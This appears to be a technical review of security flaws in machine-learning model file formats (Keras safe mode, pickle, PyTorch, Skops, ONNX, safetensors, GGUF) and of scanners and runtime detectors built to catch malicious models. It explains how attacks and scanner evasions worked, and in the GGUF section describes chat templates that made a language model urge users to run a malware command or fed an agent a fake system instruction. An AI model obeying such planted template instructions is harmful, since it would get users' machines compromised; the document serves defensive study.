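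TFSMLayer lets a Keras model use a TensorFlow SavedModel as one of its layers. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes how a `.keras` file could make Keras load an attacker's SavedModel despite safe mode. The attacker's graph would then run when someone requested a prediction, with all of TensorFlow's file and network ops available. The `.keras` file could pass every check for Python code. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* announce that Keras now blocks this layer from loading in safe mode.

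### Weights that point to other files

Safe mode controls how Keras rebuilds objects, but it "does not cover weight I/O" (reading and writing weights), according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026). Keras normally stores weights as HDF5 data, even inside a `.keras` archive, and HDF5 lets an array keep its contents in a separate file. In CVE-2026-1669, a malicious model uses this feature to point to a private file on the victim's machine, and Keras loads the file's bytes as if they were weights.

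The attacker can then recover the file from the model's predictions. If the bytes are in the bias b of a Dense layer, an input of all zeros makes Wx zero, so the output is b. Each value in b holds four bytes, so a layer with 32 outputs can reveal 128 bytes of text. Corgea's *Keras has a Local File Disclosure via HDF5 External Storage* describes another route, in which the victim saves the model again, perhaps after further training, and shares it. The new file contains the private data, and the attacker can download it.

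Corgea suggests sharing weights as NumPy `.npz` files instead, because they can't refer to other files. But Digregorio and colleagues found that `.npz` weights carried a worse risk until January 2025, since Keras read them with pickle enabled, which could run code. Someone had reported this through huntr in February 2024, apparently without success, and the developers later fixed it without an advisory.

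Keras's first fix for CVE-2026-1669 blocked external links in HDF5 files but missed virtual datasets, which combine data from several files into one array. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026) records that a model could use a virtual dataset to read other HDF5 files. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2* lists a second fix that blocks virtual datasets and applies the same checks to older `.h5` models. In August 2026, OSV's *Improper Handling of HDF5 ExternalLinks in keras-team/keras* (2026) reported that two other parts of Keras, including the function that loads only a model's weights, did not check for external links in versions up to 3.14.0.

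The original flaw could expose any file the process could read. The later flaws exposed only HDF5 files, such as the weights of other models, so the fixes, though incomplete, had reduced the damage.

A model file can also exhaust memory by overstating the size of an array. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* describes a model of a few hundred kilobytes with an array declared as 50 million rows by 50 million columns. At four bytes per number, loading it would take 10 petabytes of memory. The developers first added a check to Keras's tool for editing model files, but according to Debian's *CVE-2026-12570*, the ordinary model loader still had the flaw.

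### A setting with no value

CVE-2026-12481 arose from the difference between safe mode being off and not being set. The setting can be True (on), False (off) or None (not set). `load_model` sets it to True by default, but it may be None when a program rebuilds a single layer from its configuration without calling `load_model`.

Keras 3.14 refused embedded bytecode only if the safe-mode setting counted as true. Python treats None as false, so when the setting was None, Keras behaved as though the user had turned safe mode off. A service that rebuilt customers' layers one by one could therefore run an attacker's code, even though nobody had changed a security setting.

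OSV's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in keras-team/keras* (2026) lists only version 3.14.0 as affected, but Corgea found the same code in 3.14.1. Version 3.15.0 treats safe mode as on for every value except an explicit False.

Just over two weeks after that disclosure, another advisory described the same mistake in TorchModuleWrapper. The fix for CVE-2025-49655 had applied safe mode to this layer, but the layer still loaded pickle data when the safe mode setting was None. The description in OSV's *Keras* (2026) lists version 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but the version list in the same entry gives 3.15.0 as the first fixed release of the current series and 3.12.3 as the fix for an older series.

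### Is the filter getting better?

Safe mode is considerably harder to bypass than it was at the start of 2025. Excluding duplicates, GitLab lists one Keras advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026. The rise could reflect more people looking for flaws, and the kinds of flaw are more informative than the total. Four of the 2025 advisories describe flaws that let a file run code during an ordinary load with safe mode on, and a fifth describes a flaw that let a file download another file to a location the attacker chose.

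None of the 2026 advisories describes running Python code directly in this way. Three concern code execution, but the TFSMLayer attack runs only when the model makes a prediction, and the two involving an unset value work only if a program rebuilds layers outside `load_model`. Of the other eight, three let an attacker read files, three let an attacker write files outside the intended directory, and two exhaust memory. The file-writing flaws are still serious because another program may later run what the attacker writes.

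Many of the flaws came from checks that didn't run everywhere. The HDF5 loader never received the safe-mode setting, the weight-loading function skipped the link checks, and the first limit on array sizes protected only the editing tool. Keras has a finite number of ways to load a file, so its developers could eventually send all of them through the same checks. Similarly, a safe default for the unset value protects programmers who forget to choose.

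Attacks that reuse trusted functions are harder to eliminate. If a filter permitted only layers that do arithmetic, an attacker couldn't combine them to open a file except through a bug. But Keras also has layers that read word lists, load PyTorch components and run TensorFlow graphs, because users want those features. Developers can add another such layer in any release, as the timing of CVE-2025-49655 illustrates, and a rule that allows Keras's own classes will admit it until somebody notices the danger.

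Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that a truly safe mode in Python "isn't really possible". That seems right for a loader that must accept everything Keras can save, but it is too pessimistic about one that accepts only a short list of numerical layers and refuses every Lambda layer. JFrog suggested making such a loader possible. It would reject many legitimate models, and those it accepted would still run on TensorFlow's kernels, including any with memory errors.

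## Restricted loaders and weights-only formats

Keras's safe mode has to screen files whose format can refer to almost anything in Keras. Another approach is to use a less expressive format. If a file can't name functions, its loader doesn't need a list of dangerous ones.

| Design | Examples | What the file can hold | What the recipient must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python objects from an allowlist | PyTorch's `weights_only`, PickleBall, Skops | Numbers and references to approved Python functions and classes | The library that defines those functions and classes |
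| A graph with a small op set | ONNX, TensorFlow Lite | Numbers and a graph of standard ops | A program with kernels for those ops |
| Numbers only | safetensors | Named arrays of numbers | A program that defines the whole calculation |

### Why pickle runs code

A pickle file is a program for a simple machine built into Python. Its instructions put values on a stack, import a function or class by name, and call it with values from the stack. Pickle needs the import and call instructions because it can save almost any object, and Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function. A class's `__reduce__` method returns that function, and Python writes the function's name into the file. The loader calls whatever function the file names, so an attacker can name one that runs shell commands. The command runs during loading, before the victim uses the model.

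People have known about this danger since at least 2011, but pickle is still common. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025, about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month.

### PyTorch's weights_only setting

PyTorch's `torch.load` reads pickle files. Most people save only a model's state dict, a dictionary that maps names to tensors, and rebuilding one takes just a few functions. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `weights_only=True` limits the loader to those functions and some simple types, and stops it from importing anything while it reads the file. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6.

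In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, an attacker could still run code with the setting on. Zhou and Song (2025), in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, report that `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files, which hold a model's calculation as a program in PyTorch's own language, and that the restriction on pickle had no effect on that program. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), an apparently machine-written summary of a talk by the two researchers, says that TorchScript has over 2,000 built-in operators, including one that writes files and one that reads them. If so, PyTorch had the same problem as TensorFlow's graphs, even with a setting on that users had good reason to trust.

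OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) gives this flaw, CVE-2025-32434, a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The original report, which OSV reproduces, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described loading with the setting on as safe. PyTorch's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, which also turned the setting on by default.

A later flaw was in the restricted pickle loader itself. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes how a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. The loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object. According to a second OSV entry, it also failed to check that the number of values a file declared matched its actual data. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed both errors.

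According to PyTorch's documentation, the setting doesn't prevent denial of service, and memory corruption "might still be possible". The danger can also come after loading. A sparse tensor, for example, stores only its non-zero values and their positions. If a file supplies position 5,000,000 for a tensor with 100 places, the loader may accept both numbers as ordinary data, and the user's own code may then write far outside the tensor's memory.

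The restriction also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and found that 219 (15%) contained a model the default allowlist would refuse. Some library developers respond by turning the setting off. The text-analysis library flair does this in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without choosing to. When PyTorch refuses a file, its error message suggests either turning the setting off or adding the missing function to the allowlist. The message includes a warning to do either only if the source is trusted, but someone who just wants the model to load may not consider that.

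### Deriving an allowlist from source code

PyTorch's fixed list of allowed functions suits PyTorch's own objects, but other libraries need other functions. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to generate a separate list for each library. This is possible because the user knows which class of model a file is supposed to contain, and the library's source code shows what objects of that class are made of.

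PickleBall starts with the model's class and works through a queue:

- If a class names a rebuilding function, PickleBall lets the file import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
- If it doesn't, PickleBall lets the file import the class, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.

Suppose a `Classifier` class has one attribute, a `Tensor`, and the `Tensor` class specifies `read_weights` as the function that rebuilds it. A file may then import `Classifier` and `read_weights`, and may call only `read_weights`. Neither class specifies the function that runs shell commands, so a file that calls that function will fail to load.

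Calls are more dangerous than imports, and listing the two separately keeps the list of permitted calls short. For the 16 libraries in the study, PickleBall permitted between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 calls.

Python programs can add attributes to an object at any time, so an analysis of the source code will miss some legitimate types. When a file imports something that isn't on its list of allowed imports, PickleBall therefore substitutes a placeholder and raises an error only if something later tries to use it. Twelve flair models loaded correctly this way because their unlisted imports were for training records that weren't needed to make predictions.

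The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones:

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged | Harmless models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (80%) |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 84 | 157 (62%) |
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (94%) |

Ali and Case cite the 20% of harmless models that PickleBall rejected as a sign of how hard it is to build complete allowlists. But 44 of the 51 rejected models came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Kellas and colleagues trace those failures to files that refer to a class by a shorter name than the one in the library. Without the YOLO models, PickleBall accepted 182 of 189 harmless models (96%), compared with 157 (83%) for `weights_only`. A table of aliases could probably fix the naming problem. Until then it matters a good deal, because the YOLOv11 models had over 38 million downloads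 in a single month.

The perfect score on malicious models probably overstates the security of both restricted loaders. Two scanning projects had found 82 of the 84 models on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners. None of the attackers was trying to beat PickleBall. An attacker who did try would look for harmful combinations of the permitted functions, as attackers did with Keras's own functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack and leave the question open. A list of about 60 permitted functions is at least short enough for a person to review.

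PickleBall also needs some manual work. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries before their analysis tool could read it properly, and they reused PyTorch's allowlist for PyTorch components. The tool then took at most 30 seconds to generate an allowlist, and enforcing it typically made loading about 2% slower.

### Skops and the fields nobody checked

Skops is a format for saving models from scikit-learn, a library of mostly non-neural machine-learning methods. It describes a model in JSON instead of using pickle. Before loading a file, the user requests a list of the types in it that aren't trusted by default, then approves or rejects them.

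Digregorio and colleagues found that the list could be wrong. Each entry in the file has several fields, and for two kinds of entry Skops checked different fields from the ones it used:

| Flaw | What Skops checked | What Skops used |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54413 | The module and class in the entry | A further field, which chose what to fetch from an object |
| CVE-2025-54412 | The module and class together | Only the class field, as the name of a function in one of Python's standard modules |

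In both cases, an attacker could put a harmless name in the field Skops showed the user and make a different function run. Even a careful user would have approved the file, because the list showed nothing suspicious. Skops 0.12.0 fixed both flaws by making the checked fields match what the loader uses. The researchers also found that the part of Skops that writes a model's documentation could silently fall back to the pickle-based joblib format.

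These flaws are more a problem with the code than with the idea of an allowlist. The safest way to write such a loader is to look up the object first and then check that exact object, so that the loader can't interpret the file one way for the check and another way for the lookup.

### ONNX and TensorFlow Lite

Many frameworks can export models to ONNX, a format that, like GraphDef, stores a graph of named ops in a protocol buffer. The standard ONNX ops do calculations, including branches and loops, and none opens a file or network connection. Bugs in the kernels remain a risk, as with an arithmetic-only allowlist. According to Digregorio and colleagues, scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving models.

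TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT, is similar. Its built-in ops can have memory errors, like the convolution bug described earlier, but they are not designed to access files.

Both formats let developers add ops, which can undo this advantage. An ONNX file can name a custom op, but the recipient's program has to load the compiled code for it from a separate library. An attacker who supplies only the model therefore depends on what the recipient has installed. If the model comes with instructions to install a library as well, following them is dangerous because the library is ordinary compiled code.

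TensorFlow Lite's Flex extension lets a model use ops from full TensorFlow. The security company Promptfoo describes a demonstration file on Hugging Face that contains Flex versions of ReadFile, WriteFile and PrintV2. None of the other scanners that Hugging Face uses flagged it, and two of them don't support the format. The file works only if the program running it includes Flex. A phone app with only the built-in ops would refuse it, but the full TensorFlow package for Python has normally included Flex support. Promptfoo also lists an op for "arbitrary Python execution", but this is only the node that `tf.py_function` leaves in a graph, so it should fail in a new process.

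An ONNX model can also reach other files through its weights. A protocol buffer can't exceed 2 gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, so a large ONNX model keeps its weights in separate files and records their paths. If the loader doesn't check these paths, a model can point it to a private file outside the model's directory, much like the HDF5 flaw in Keras. The ONNX library had this flaw (CVE-2022-25882), and the first fix was incomplete (CVE-2024-27318).

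Published tables of safe and unsafe formats can be misleading. Hugging Face's documentation marks SavedModel as safe to download without running arbitrary code, and a table from the security company Snyk lists ONNX, but not SavedModel, as able to contain a code-execution exploit. TensorFlow's own policy contradicts both sources on SavedModel. Snyk's table covers only code that runs during deserialization, but loading a SavedModel also runs its initializers.

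### Why safetensors has no place for code

Hugging Face created safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A file has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the raw numbers. For the small layer in the earlier example, with its 2 × 2 matrix W and its column b, the header would look like this:

```
{"W": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]},
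 "b": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 1], "data_offsets": [16, 24]}}
```

Each F32 number takes four bytes, so W, which has four numbers, fills bytes 0 to 15, and b, which has two, fills bytes 16 to 23. The loader can check that every shape matches its offsets, that the arrays leave no gaps, and that the file ends after 24 bytes of data.

The header has no field for an op, a function or a path to another file, so it can't specify even a simple operation such as multiplying W by the input. It can hold notes, but only as plain text. An attacker who controls every byte of the file can therefore choose only numbers, names and notes, unless the code that reads the file has a bug.

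That code is short. Hugging Face's developers counted about 400 lines in their library, compared with 210,000 in the one for HDF5. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the safetensors library for two person-weeks and found no high-severity flaws. They praised its memory safety, which is largely due to Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. They were less satisfied with its arithmetic because a calculation of a tensor's size could overflow.

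Dahlgren and colleagues' most notable finding was that the safetensors loader didn't check where the data ended. An attacker could append anything to a valid file, or even make one file valid in two formats, so that two programs would read different models from it. Hugging Face fixed this, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended replacing JSON, because JSON parsers handle details such as repeated names differently. The format still uses JSON, but its rules now forbid repeated names.

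By April 2026, safetensors had become the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) adds that the format's developers are working with PyTorch's so that PyTorch itself may use it.

### Trusting the program that defines the model

Like a TensorFlow checkpoint, a safetensors file needs a program that defines the calculation. Digregorio and colleagues write that formats like this "merely shift the trust problem". For a common type of model, the program is usually a library the user already has, such as Hugging Face's Transformers. The shift is then a real improvement, because the user trusts one widely used library instead of code from thousands of strangers.

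A new type of model may need code that no library has yet. Its author can put Python files in the repository next to the weights, and the Hugging Face libraries are supposed to run them only if the user agrees by setting `trust_remote_code`. In 2026, researchers found that this check could fail.

Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports on three flaws that the company Zafran Security found in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another:

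- **CVE-2026-44827.** If the user hadn't asked for a custom program, the loader turned Python's empty value into a file name and looked for that file in the repository. The check didn't consider this file, so the loader ran it without consent.
- **CVE-2026-45804.** The library contacted the repository twice, and checked only what it received the first time. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds, could get unchecked code to run.
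- **CVE-2026-44513.** This covers three more variants, one of which skipped the check when the user loaded a copy already on disk.

The attacker with a 0.3-second window would usually miss it. But Zafran noted that someone who controlled a popular repository could briefly switch the configuration and catch some of the many people downloading from it. Diffusers 0.38.0, released in May 2026, closed all of these gaps by moving the check to the step that loads the code.

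The CERT Coordination Center reported a milder flaw in Transformers that September. Its notice, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), explains that one of the library's functions copied a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent. If the user refused, the library didn't run the file but left it in a cache, where a later load that the user did trust might use it. There was no patch when the center published the notice.

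None of these flaws was in safetensors, so a user whose weights were all in that format could still have run an attacker's code. To get the full benefit of a weights-only format, a user has to either refuse repositories that include their own code or run that code in a sandbox.

### Malware in GGUF files

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on a personal computer with programs such as llama.cpp. A GGUF file contains mostly weights, but also a table of settings, including the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads.

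In November 2026, attackers were using this template. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*).

In the larger campaign, Mir2k, an attacker published two models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. The program gives an attacker remote control of the computer. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that the header points to, so they skipped the extra bytes and the models worked normally. On 26 November the attacker changed both chat templates to include a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command would extract the program from the model file and start it.

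When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the other attacker's template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This attack works only if the model is acting as an agent that can run commands.

Loading these files ran none of the attackers' code outside the template engine, which programs like llama.cpp restrict so that it can't reach the operating system. The weights played no part in either attack. A person or an agent had to run the command, so "2400+ victims" is too strong. Düzgün says the figure counts downloads rather than people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before the change received the hidden program without the instruction to start it.

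Safetensors would have stopped the half of the Mir2k attack that relied on extra bytes at the end of the file, since its loader now rejects such files. GGUF loaders could do the same. The other half, which used the chat template, would still work, because models in safetensors have chat templates too, in a separate file. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* recommends comparing a downloaded file's hash with a known good value, at least for users who can't run the model in isolation. This would reveal a template changed after a review, but not one that was malicious from the start.

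### Moving an existing model to a safer format

Converting a pickle file to safetensors can itself be dangerous because the converter normally has to load the pickle file first. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own converter could run an attacker's code. Anyone converting an untrusted model should do it in a sandbox.

Conversion also helps only if people use the converted file. Anyone can run Hugging Face's online converter on a public repository, and it sends the new file to the owner for approval. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) studied 43,596 of these requests in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* and found that most owners ignored them. Owners who accept often keep the pickle file as well, and conversion doesn't protect programs that still load it.

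A program can read the values in a SavedModel's checkpoint without running the graph, which gives TensorFlow users an easier start. The recipient must then rewrite the model's calculation in trusted code, which is practical for a standard image classifier but much harder for an unusual model. The tensors in a safetensors file can't hold a path like `vocab_path`, but they can set a switch like `debug` if the trusted code has one.

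## Detecting malicious models by watching them run

People still download SavedModels and pickle files from strangers, and with a reliable detector they would know which ones to avoid. According to TensorFlow's security policy, reliable detection isn't currently possible. Researchers published three detectors in 2026 that run each model and record what it does to the machine. Two of them caught many attacks with very few false alarms, so the policy looks too pessimistic for a site that screens thousands of uploads. It is still right for someone deciding whether to run a stranger's model without a sandbox, because a model can run harmlessly during a test and do damage later.

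### Matching names against a denylist

Most scanners are static, meaning they read a model file without running it. A typical one lists the functions or ops named in the file and reports any that are on its denylist. This takes a few seconds and can't set off an attack, but it leads to two kinds of error.

A scanner misses an attack if the attacker uses an equivalent function that isn't on its list of forbidden functions. Kellas and colleagues got a forbidden function past ModelScan by referring to it through a module that the scanner trusted. In *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) inserted attacks into 1,000 harmless models. ModelScan and PickleScan, a similar tool, each caught all 1,000 when the attacks were known from earlier malicious models, but only 44 when the attacks used functions from little-known Python packages.

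The other error is a false alarm. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes both errors to the fact that these tools look for particular names instead of analyzing what the code does. Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious.

Both errors affect TensorFlow models too. ModelScan missed all four TensorAbuse attacks when Zhu and colleagues tried it. In Ali and Case's later test, it flagged two of them because they contained RPC ops. Another scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four because they contained ops that save and restore weights. Ali and Case counted none of these as detections, because both tools also flag harmless models with the same ops. This judgment is clearly right for ModelAudit but harsher on ModelScan, since few finished models need RPC ops.

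### How Hugging Face's scanners labeled eleven test files

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models and shows the most severe result as the file's label. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Keras and Skops attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded some ordinary Keras models for comparison. Each attack opened a command shell, and the researchers did not try to disguise it.

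| Test file | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras` file naming a function that starts programs | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file reusing Keras's own functions | Yes | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| HDF5 file with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
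| Two Skops files that mislead the user's check | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Pickle file with a `.skops` name | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two files with a harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two files without a Lambda layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Two other scanners, Picklescan and the general antivirus program ClamAV, flagged none of the eleven files. Picklescan relied on the file name, so it reported that the malicious pickle file was "not a pickle". It recognized the file after the researchers gave it a more common extension.

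Hugging Face's final label was "Unsafe" for four of the seven malicious files and "Safe" for two, and one never got a label. The two "Safe" labels are the most worrying result, because no scanner on the site supported those files' format, Skops, and "Not checked" would have been accurate. The labels matter because 39 of the 53 people in the researchers' survey said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners.

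Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, and the scanners may have improved since. The false alarms on Lambda layers come from a deliberate rule, and a cautious user might want that warning. But JFrog wrongly reported that the harmless layers contained malicious code.

### Recording system calls

Dynamic analysis avoids the problem of equivalent names. The analyst loads and runs the model on a monitored machine and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. An attacker can choose among many functions for reading a private key, but nearly all of them make the same few system calls.

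It is hard to tell which system calls a model is responsible for, because loading one model can produce thousands of them, most from the framework, its supporting libraries and the graphics software. An earlier tool, ModelTracer, treated a few kinds of call as suspicious wherever they came from, including opening a network socket and starting a program. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms. In one case that Digregorio and colleagues investigated, the call to open a socket came from a library that Python was importing, not from the model.

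Of the three new detectors, RE-MOAT lists what a framework normally does and flags everything else, ModelShield looks for known sequences of harmful actions, and DynaHug learns how often each system call normally occurs.

### RE-MOAT and its list of expected actions

RE-MOAT, which Digregorio and colleagues described in June 2026, relies on a framework doing much the same things for every model. Loading a model file involves reading it and reserving memory, but shouldn't involve contacting a server or starting a shell.

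To build the list of expected actions, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated, including 100 SavedModels, and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face. They checked each new kind of action by hand to make sure an attacker couldn't abuse it. The finished list has only 27 entries across TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. RE-MOAT starts recording just before the call that loads or runs the model and stops just after it. It imports the libraries and sets up the hardware beforehand, which keeps most of the framework's start-up activity out of the record.

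The researchers tested RE-MOAT on the four TensorAbuse attacks and on 27 others, which used eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, plus the then-undisclosed TFSMLayer flaw. It detected all 31. They didn't change the list after writing the attacks, and they ran old or unprotected versions of the frameworks, so the test reasonably approximates how RE-MOAT would perform against previously unknown flaws. They had found the TFSMLayer flaw through RE-MOAT, when they noticed it in the log of a harmless Keras model.

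For TensorFlow, however, RE-MOAT covers only inference, so it would miss an attack in a SavedModel's initializer, which runs before the recording starts. This gap is probably easy to close, since the researchers estimate that an experienced analyst can add support for a whole framework in one or two working days.

### ModelShield and its 195 patterns

Ali and Case's ModelShield, from November 2026, wraps the functions that load and run models, such as `tf.saved_model.load`. When a program calls one of these functions, the wrapper labels the current thread (one line of execution within a program) and records whether the model is loading or running. A monitor in the operating-system kernel reads the label at every system call. If the thread starts another thread or program, the monitor copies the label to it, so ModelShield can trace a command back to the model even if a shell ran it.

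ModelShield then compares the labeled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. The pattern for stealing a login key, for example, has four steps: open the key file, read it, connect to an outside address and send data over that connection. For theft patterns, ModelShield can also check that the amount sent roughly matches the amount read. This avoids an alarm when a model reads one file and separately downloads another. To test a model's behavior at inference, ModelShield generates a suitable input, such as a random image.

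The label covers everything that happens inside the wrapped call, including the framework's own work. In the TensorAbuse test that reveals the victim's network address, ModelShield reported theft of hardware information because it had recorded a read of the processor's details followed by a network message. The alarm was correct, but its explanation was probably wrong, because the read was probably TensorFlow checking its hardware.

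ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion variants, including the four TensorAbuse attacks. The best static scanner caught 19 of the other 25. ModelShield's result is good but narrower than it sounds, because those 25 variants all contain the same attack, which reads a private login key, and differ only in the functions they call or how the file is packaged. A tool that ignores the packaging should therefore catch either all of them or none.

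The patterns are still a denylist, of behaviors instead of names, and somebody has to think of each one. Ali and Case used a language model, GPT-5.5, to review the records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one that ran a system command, and they added a pattern for it. It also flagged at least one harmless model as malicious with high confidence.

### DynaHug and its statistical profile

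Nambiar and colleagues' DynaHug (April 2026) loads about 2,000 popular PyTorch models made for the same task, such as text generation, and counts each kind of system call. A statistical method called a one-class support vector machine learns the normal range of these counts from harmless models alone, which is useful because malicious examples are scarce. DynaHug flags any model whose counts fall outside that range, so it doesn't need a list of good or bad actions.

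| Task | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Real malicious models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 14 of 2,025 | 25 of 25 |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 15 of 2,004 | 4 of 4 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 10 of 2,017 | 13 of 17 |

Nearly all the malicious models were ones that the researchers had made by inserting attacks into harmless models, so the last column is the better guide to real attacks, despite its small numbers. (The paper's text says that DynaHug caught at least 92.8% of real malicious models in every group, but 13 of 17 is 76%.)

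DynaHug did much worse when other people tested it. Ali and Case ran it on the test set from the PickleBall study, and it flagged all 336 files, including the 252 harmless ones. They used the version trained on text-generation models, which isn't meant for other kinds of model. But Nambiar and colleagues themselves note that these records vary with the software and hardware, so a new user would probably have to retrain DynaHug. It also covers only the loading of PyTorch models, so TensorFlow users can't use it yet.

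### Results on the same test set

Both research teams also tested their own tools on the PickleBall files. The totals differ slightly because Digregorio and colleagues left out three Windows attacks and corrected a label.

| Tool | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 of 254 | 21 of 80 |
| ModelShield | 0 of 252 | 37 of 84 |
| DynaHug | 252 of 252 | 0 of 84 |
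| ModelScan | 16 of 252 | 9 of 84 |

RE-MOAT and ModelShield missed far more of the files labelled malicious than ModelScan did, mainly because many of those files do no harm. Some only print a message, and others crash before doing anything. Digregorio and colleagues argue that such files don't threaten the computer. If these files are counted as harmless, RE-MOAT makes no errors. That is a fair way to measure harm, but a file that prints a message while loading has still run code, and a cautious site might reject it for that reason.

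Nine of ModelShield's misses are more serious because the attacks could have worked on a victim's computer. Four were written for Windows, and ModelShield runs on Linux. The other five needed Python packages that weren't installed, and ModelShield caught them once the packages were installed.

The zeros in the table are also uncertain, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 252 harmless files could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1%. The evidence for RE-MOAT is stronger because it raised no false alarms in a scan of 77,974 files from Hugging Face.

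### How many malicious models there are

Several of these studies also searched public hubs for malicious models. The figures for Zhao and colleagues are as Ali and Case report them.

| Search | Models or files checked | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | over 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, with RE-MOAT | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
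| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

All these models were on Hugging Face. Ali and Case also checked 40,000 models on ModelScope and Kaggle, bringing their total to 145,000, and found nothing malicious on those two sites. The rates are minimums, because each search counted only what its tool detected, and the methods differ too much to show a trend. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had reported "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, far more than these searches found, but suspicious features are much more common than attacks.

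With so few malicious models, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. Suppose a site receives 100,000 models, of which 40 are malicious. A detector with DynaHug's false-alarm rate for text classification, 1.4%, would flag about 1,400 harmless models, and the site's staff would have to separate these from the malicious ones.

Most of the 41 models look like security researchers' experiments. Many have names that refer to ways of evading a scanner, and 35 had no downloads. Ali and Case describe two as real malware. One of these, disguised as a language model, connected to an attacker's server and waited for commands. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. Of all 41 models, they had flagged only six in full and one in part.

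Of the same 41 models, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These shares can't be used to rank ModelShield against the others, because Ali and Case measured them only on models from their own search. A malicious model that ModelShield missed and another scanner caught would not be in the sample. A fairer test uses the eight malicious models that the static scanners had found among 10,000. ModelShield detected five of them. Two of the others crashed the framework before their attacks could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it.

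ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 for ModelScan, and one copy can check about 4,900 models a day. Fifteen copies could check Hugging Face's roughly two million models in a month, so cost is not a serious obstacle for a large site.

None of the 41 was a SavedModel. Only 0.8% of the models Ali and Case scanned were TensorFlow or Keras models, and RE-MOAT's search covered only PyTorch and Keras files. The evidence that these tools can catch a malicious SavedModel therefore comes mostly from the four TensorAbuse attacks, which were already public.

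### Attacks that wait

A dynamic detector can catch only what a model does during the test. An attacker can make a model misbehave only on a certain date, on a particular company's computer or when given a special input. Because a TensorFlow graph can branch, a malicious image classifier could write to a file only when four particular pixels have values the attacker chose. With 256 possible values per pixel, a random test image would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. The attacker could send the right image later or wait for a victim to use one. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the next run will be safe, even on the same machine.

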